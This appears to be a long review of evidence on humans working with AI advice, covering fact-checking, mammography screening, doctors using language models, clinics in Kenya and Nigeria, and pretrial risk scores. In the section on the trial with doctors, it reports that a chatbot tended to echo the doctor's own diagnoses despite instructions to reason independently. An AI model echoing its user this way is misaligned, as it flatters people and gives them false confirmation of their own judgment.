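| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
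| People see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Advice helped people who had to judge every statement, but most of the AI's value came from deciding cases itself. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its advice on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI was unsure about those remaining statements, and people learn very little from a probability near 50%.

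Even the best arrangements justify the human time only when errors are fairly costly. If that time costs $1 a minute, selective automation without advice costs about 27 cents more per statement than the AI alone and prevents 1.4 errors per 100 statements, so it saves money only if an error costs more than about $19.

Predictions from the first experiment matched the results of the second reasonably well, and were off by at most 1.6 points. The largest error was for people without advice, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, which the method's main assumption ignores.

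Participants underused the advice mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI would have added only 0.1. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it relies on further assumptions about how people form their opinions.

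The 2026 revision also estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. On its own, the model was right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. Showing people the AI's probability for every statement and letting them decide would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than its score, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

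### Would experts use the advice better?

Experts should be right more often than amateurs when the AI is unsure, so an organisation might reasonably send them more cases. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also gave the AI's confident advice too little weight, apparently for a different reason. Moehring, who worked on both experiments, told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that the radiologists judged the accuracy of their own readings about right but neglected the AI.

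On a scale where 1 is full weight, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight of about 0.25 and their own nearly 1, while the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence 0.8 and their own 1.6. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs do the reverse. Two experiments with different tasks cannot settle whether this is true. If it is, a radiologist needs evidence of how good the AI is, and an amateur needs evidence of their own mistakes. Seeing the right answer after each statement did not correct the fact-checkers' overconfidence within 30 statements.

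Uncertain advice barely helped the fact-checkers, but it made the radiologists less accurate, probably because they double-counted information they shared with the AI. The fact-checkers had less shared information to double-count, since their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Hiding uncertain predictions would therefore have prevented this loss of accuracy among the radiologists and made almost no difference to the fact-checkers.

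The cut-offs of 33% and 69% apply only to these people, this AI and this task. A hospital would have to measure V(x) for its own doctors, using cases with known answers. A lender or a court would find that harder, because it sees only some of the outcomes.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Better use of advice matters most when a person must make every decision. A statistical rule that combined the AI's probability with the fact-checkers' stated probabilities scored 75.3%, hardly better than selective automation but about two percentage points better than people who saw the advice and decided every case themselves.

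Many designers hoped that explanations would close this gap by showing people when the AI's reasoning was wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 recruits, some of whom failed a screening test. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

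One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted influential words or phrases, and for logic questions they gave a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People scored 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw the standard explanation. Adding explanations produced no significant gain in any of the three tasks, even though participants learned the right answer after each item. In the pooled experiments, such feedback was associated with better results from explanations.

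Explanations generally made people accept the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often but did not become significantly more accurate, because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

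An explanation can reduce overreliance on AI if it makes the AI's errors easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

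The drawn route reduced the share of wrong suggestions people accepted in large mazes, which took much more work to solve unaided, but not in small and medium ones. A written list of turns was no better than no explanation, because it was laborious to follow. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

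These results fit the rule for when a check is worth the effort. They also help explain the failure with reviews, since a few highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, and a careful person still has to read it. Few medical or lending predictions come with anything as easy to check as whether a line crosses a wall. A link to the exact sentence in a patient's record that supports a claim may come close.

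The evidence that confidence scores help is indirect. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without a score, so their experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from the score. The fact-checkers saw calibrated probabilities and still overruled strong ones. The display can be simple, though, since the fact-checkers did as well with three possible values (24%, 57% and 81%) as with exact probabilities. Scores also have to match the model's real error rate, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct those of their review model, which originally did not.

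### Who should give an opinion first?

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

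| | AI's advice shown at once | Advice after a decision, a delay or a click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |

The delays and extra steps made people better at rejecting bad advice but not more accurate overall, so people must also have rejected more good advice. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. The warning about low confidence made no significant difference. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the obstacles significantly helped people who enjoy mental effort when the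 AI was wrong, but not people who don't.

An organisation might still want these obstacles where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. Otherwise, they would add time to each decision without improving accuracy.

Doctors can also consult a chatbot before or after assessing a case themselves. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial led by Selin Everett at Stanford, tested both orders with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analysed a written case first, while in the other, the doctor gave an assessment before seeing the AI's. The system then summarised where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and the doctor could discuss the case with it.

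Cohen reports in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* that doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources. With AI help, they scored 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly more than either assisted group. Doctors took 631 seconds a case when the AI went first and 688 when they went first, but this difference was not significant in the main analysis.

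The trial also showed that when the doctor went first, the AI tended to repeat what the doctor had written, despite instructions to reason independently. Cohen reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice. Designers could avoid this by having the AI assess the case without seeing the doctor's diagnoses, and showing its assessment only after the doctor has committed to theirs.

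### Objections to automating the confident cases

Some organisations cannot automate even when the AI is more accurate, because the law or the public expects a person to make the decision and answer for it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this preference may apply even to fact-checking. Following it in their experiment would have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the human time from 20 to 45 seconds a statement. A court might gladly accept those losses to have someone who can explain a decision and hear an objection to it.

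But requiring a person to sign off on a decision doesn't guarantee that they exercise judgment. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on an AI can give up their responsibility while appearing to keep it. If a reviewer only glances at high-confidence recommendations before approving them, the organisation pays for very little checking. Some breast-screening trials reduce human review by using the AI's risk score to determine whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram.

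Rare cases are harder, because an AI can be calibrated on average but badly wrong about a small group. Suppose an AI gives a 95% probability of yes in each of 1,000 cases, and the answer is yes in 950 of them. The AI could be right in 946 of 980 ordinary cases but in only 4 of 20 cases that involve an unusual condition. The rule would automate all 1,000, so no person would see the 16 mistakes in the unusual group.

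Having people review a random sample of these cases helps, but slowly. A 5% sample would contain one unusual case on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. An organisation that knows which kinds of case are unusual can measure accuracy for them separately, or send them to people however confident the AI is, but it can't do either for a kind nobody has thought of.

Having people review every case may not catch these mistakes either. In each set of 50 reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI made 8 mistakes, only one of them among its 25 most confident answers. They note that people may find such confident errors difficult and slow to detect. The fact-checkers also worked least when the AI was most confident, which is when a reviewer would need to catch a rare failure.

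Selective automation also leaves people with only the difficult cases. They will make more mistakes per case than before, so a manager who doesn't adjust for difficulty could conclude that they have got worse at the job. The work may also be more tiring. If so, the rule would overstate V(x), because researchers measured it while people judged a mix of easy and hard cases.

In the second fact-checking experiment, participants under selective automation judged only the statements the AI was unsure about. The overall results were somewhat reassuring, falling within 0.2 points of the predictions made from mixed cases. But participants judged just eight statements in a row under each arrangement, far too few to show how a year of hard cases would affect their judgment. Seeing only uncertain cases could also help people stay attentive. People searching baggage images missed fewer tools when tools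 were common, and a queue of uncertain cases should contain a more even mix of answers than the full caseload.

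## Trials with doctors and patients

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden tested a cautious way of dividing work between radiologists and AI. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI's estimate of risk determined whether a second radiologist read it too. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

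Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Transpara 1.7.0, an AI image-analysis system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading. For roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they had instructions to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

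Sixteen radiologists took part. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same radiologists read mammograms from both groups.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew quickly afterward. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and with counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

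| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
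| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

### Why "no worse" is not the same as "better"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the standard rate. The estimated ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The arrangement passed narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was below 1.2.

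The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Per 100,000 women screened, the best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which fairly describes the trial's counts of 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

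Even without proof that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, it is more efficient for a hospital if it misses about as many cancers as before with 44% fewer readings and the software costs less than the radiologists' time it saves. Hernström and colleagues say that an economic analysis is under way.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

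with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Two large groups formed at random should have about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the group screened with AI and 355 in the other. Many of the extra 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found a round or two later, in which case the AI helped radiologists find them earlier. Others may be cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and treating those harms patients without benefiting them.

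The types of cancer found are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and the lowest grade of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that have not spread into nearby tissue) did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers were early discoveries, because finding cancers early leaves fewer to find later in the group screened with AI.

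### Changing who reads what

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment only advised radiologists, and on average they gained nothing from it. In MASAI, the AI also changed how radiologists divided their time. Most mammograms got one reading instead of two, and only the few most likely to show cancer got a second.

Radiologists also knew from the score how likely cancer was before they looked at a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to search harder in high-risk mammograms and to be less willing to call women back over doubtful findings in low-risk ones. This fits the visual-search experiments, in which people missed fewer targets when targets were common.

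The radiologists used their own judgment and called back only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk category, which helped to prevent a rise in false alarms. They also learned from the tests on recalled women whether their suspicions were right. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this difference could reflect learning, but it could also be due to chance.

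Two earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary used AI to send additional mammograms for review, and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. The larger gain in MASAI may be due to how it divided the work, but the studies also used different software. MASAI tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows a gain over standard practice but can't establish synergy.

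The results may not apply to every screening programme. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist interviewed in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

### Doctors using language models on written cases

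Most trials of language models with doctors have used written cases, because researchers can prepare an answer key and no patient is at risk. But a written case gives the doctor findings that someone else has collected. In a clinic, the doctor has to ask the right questions and notice the right signs before any adviser can help.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 doctors in late 2023. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use the model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases and earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, and choosing the next steps.

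Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* reports that doctors with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it 565, which was also not a significant difference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

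The trial did not test why doctors with the model did so much worse than the model alone. One explanation Goh and colleagues discuss is that doctors lacked practice in writing prompts. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because the model can write out evidence for every diagnosis in seconds, while a doctor may see no need to. If so, the gap in points would exaggerate the gap in correct diagnoses. Doctors came much closer to the AI's score in *From Tool to Teammate*, the later trial that used a customised GPT-4 and varied whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first.

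Goh and colleagues then tested treatment decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 doctors worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving information in stages. They answered questions about which tests to order, which treatments to choose and how to balance the risks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 46 doctors could use GPT-4 and 46 had only their usual sources.

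Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and did about as well as the model alone. They also took about two minutes longer per case. Whether the extra time was worthwhile depends on how much harm the better answers would prevent, which the scores don't measure.

The results of the diagnosis and treatment trials may be consistent. The diagnosis trial found no clear gain from GPT-4, but it was small, and its interval for the gain ran from −4 to 8 points, which includes the 6.5-point gain in treatment decisions.

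The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has reported larger gains from a trial with the newer GPT-4o. In *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, 249 doctors in Kenya, Indonesia and the Netherlands answered written cases with or without the model. Access to the model raised scores by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands. The cases covered common problems such as infections, chest complaints and fatigue, and ran from the first questions to follow-up care. Markers used guidelines suited to each country, according to the trial summary in Veeva's *The Big Unknown*.

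These gains are hard to compare with Goh and colleagues' results because the control groups had different resources. According to the ILO trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, doctors in the control group had neither GPT-4 nor any other online resource. Goh and colleagues' control groups could search Google or consult UpToDate, a medical reference service. Part of the gain in the ILO trial may therefore come from being able to look things up at all. The gain should be smaller in a hospital whose doctors already have good reference sources.

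The ranking of the countries suggests that a language model helps most where doctors have less support, but the trial doesn't establish that a country's resources caused the difference, because the doctors, their training and the marking guidelines also differed between countries.

### Where members of the public lose the answer

People without medical training have more trouble getting a useful answer from a model. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search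 engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases. They did no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing what to do.

In their conversations with the models, participants often left out important symptoms, so the models had less information than the scenario provided. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 65% to 73% of conversations, and many participants whose model did mention one left it out of their final answer. The models typically suggested more than one condition, and participants had little basis for choosing between them.

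By rough subtraction, 20 to 30 percentage points were lost between the scenario and the model's replies, and at least another 30 between the replies and the participants' answers. A model could reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms and the second by clearly ranking its suggestions, whereas more medical knowledge would do little to reduce either.

The participants worked from written scenarios and had no real symptoms. A person in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. Doctors should do better at both stages because they know which symptoms matter and can judge the suggestions.

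### Real patients in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model during ordinary appointments. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult checks them and warns of possible mistakes, but the officer can ignore the warning.

*AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Reviewers judged the errors from written records, which the tool had helped officers improve.

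Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The main analysis covers 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

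Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. Adjusted for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the share of patients seen with AI differed between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. In the invented example below, AI reduces failures at both clinics but appears to increase them overall, because more of the patients seen with AI attend the clinic with sicker people.

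| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 10 of 200 (5%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 800 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A large effect is therefore unlikely. A small benefit is possible, but the trial had limited power to detect one because so few treatments failed. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

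Two weeks is also too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign she says she would have missed without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and prescribed medicine. Missing the defect might not have counted as a treatment failure, because such a child could seem well two weeks later.

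The written records improved more clearly. In the 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 70% higher with AI. But the trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the unnecessary use of malaria drugs or the treatment of high blood pressure.

The median appointment lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although appointments with AI were slightly longer overall. Running the model cost about 4 cents a patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. On these figures, the tool could pay for itself even if it didn't improve anyone's health. However, the researchers had not planned the spending analysis in advance, and the 4 cents does not include the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

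The officers often didn't follow the advice fully. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious warning, and judged 92% of its responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

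### Patients seen twice in Nigeria

Experts who read only a patient's record can't know what the health worker failed to write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by having a doctor examine the same patients. The study covered 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker saw the patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the patient independently, provided the actual treatment and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The model's advice never affected the patients' care, so the study measures the quality of decisions but not their effect on health.

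The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits after seeing the advice, and in 95% they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans left out needed medicines less often, by 2.5 percentage points, but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

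For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who had never met them also used the records to rate the plans. The table shows how the ratings changed after the model's advice.

| Change after the model's advice | Academic doctors who read the records | Doctors who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points (not significant) |
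| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points (not significant) |
| Plans judged less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 points | −7.1 points (not significant) |

The academic doctors saw a clear improvement where the examining doctors did not. The academic doctors may still have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement was over patients with high blood pressure, for whom they may have given more weight to long-term risks. The examining doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to follow a more demanding treatment. Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the examining doctors' ratings were extreme or had changed sharply, so the figures do not describe a typical visit.

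Laboratory tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. After receiving the model's advice, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and only one (3.7%) was positive. When the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms much more widely, about 11% of tests were positive, so the model was poor at identifying which patients to test. The health workers also added 15 tests for urinary infections, one of which was positive. At 50 cents a test, finding that infection cost $7.50, which could be worthwhile if the tests take little time and the risk of unnecessary antibiotics is small.

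The health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to follow. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the examining doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer.

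Poor notes explain only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

The Nigerian results also make the experts' criticism of the Kenyan officers less certain. Those experts judged the officers' decisions from written information, as the academic doctors in Nigeria did. Some officers who rejected a warning may have seen something in the patient that they did not record. A trial could check this by having a second clinician examine patients soon after an officer rejects a serious warning.

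## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Like the clinical officers in Nairobi, judges and social workers who reject an algorithm's advice can argue that they may know something about the person that is missing from the algorithm's data.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions used such scores.

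Most of these tools are much simpler than medical AI. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reproduces the one Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, a list of yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six-level scales, and flags defendants who may commit a violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, taking into account the jurisdiction's resources and how much risk it will tolerate. The same ratings can therefore lead to different recommendations in different counties.

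### What the simulation promised

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City, where the law required bail judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They estimated that letting the algorithm choose whom to release could cut misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing misconduct.

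The researchers also tested the algorithm without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, since they knew how those defendants later behaved, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until its release rate matched that of stricter judges. The algorithm chose better than the stricter judges had.

These estimates apply when the algorithm makes the decision. If a judge sees the score and then decides, the gain depends on how often the score changes the judge's decision and whether those changes are improvements.

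### One judge in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a trial that tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, one judge received the Public Safety Assessment's ratings and recommendation at a randomly chosen half of hearings. At each hearing, the judge either released the defendant on a promise to return to court or required cash bail. The published analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

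As with refused loans, some outcomes are missing, but random assignment still lets researchers measure the change in the judge's errors. In an invented example, the judge sees 1,000 defendants without the score and releases 750 without bail, of whom 135 miss court. With the score, the judge releases 760 of another 1,000 without bail, and 130 miss court.

Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released without bail. If the judge released five fewer of these people without bail when using the score, five more of them had to post it. But the judge required bail from 10 fewer people in total, so 15 fewer people had to post it unnecessarily. The score therefore prevented 20 errors (five mistaken releases and 15 unnecessary bail requirements), although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

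In the real trial, the score did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge saw the PSA's advice, the override rate was about 25%. A Harvard news article, also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports that the judge rejected the advice in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that is the rate of disagreement at hearings where the judge hadn't seen it. The judge required cash bail about equally often with the PSA (25.6%) and without it (25.2%).

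The advice therefore removed only about a fifth of the disagreements. Even if the PSA had been as good as the simulated New York algorithm, changing a fifth of the disputed decisions might have achieved a fifth of the 25% gain, or about 5%. About 18% of defendants in Dane County missed court, so the improvement would be less than one percentage point, too small for a trial of this size to detect.

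But the PSA was probably worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following every PSA recommendation would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in the number of released people who missed court or committed a crime. In the analysis of missed court dates, the judge's own decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary bail order was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Following the PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also too harsh.

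James Greiner, one of the researchers, told Harvard that the algorithm seemed to predict misconduct too often. It may still have ranked defendants usefully by risk. If so, the county could correct the advice by raising the risk level at which the algorithm recommends bail.

Because the trial had only one judge, differences between judges can't explain the result, but the trial also can't show how other judges would respond. The judge may have been unusually good, or may have learned from the PSA and applied its lessons at hearings without it, which would hide some of its benefit.

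An earlier analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, suggested that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky, but had no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### Kentucky's reform fades

Statewide studies cover many judges but have to rely on policy changes instead of random assignment. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using data on more than a million cases.

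The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). The total share released, with or without bail, rose only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to post bail would otherwise have paid it. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased, so the results were much worse than the simulation had predicted.

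Some of the reform's effect came from the recommendation itself. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From then on, they also received recommendations to be lenient in cases below a cut-off score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. Recommending leniency made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in cases near the cut-off. For example, if they had been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they would be lenient in about 39 to 42 with it.

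Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release them. This could make judges follow bad advice as well as good.

Kentucky also ran a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) reports that the programme cut the total time arrestees spent in jail by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect on detention was large because release did not depend on judges following advice, so the results don't show whether judges decide better with a score.

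The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool widened racial disparities in pretrial release, while Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after accounting for different regional trends. An earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), helps to reconcile these seemingly contradictory findings. Judges in counties with a larger white population responded more to the recommendations, which widened the statewide gap even where individual judges treated everyone alike.

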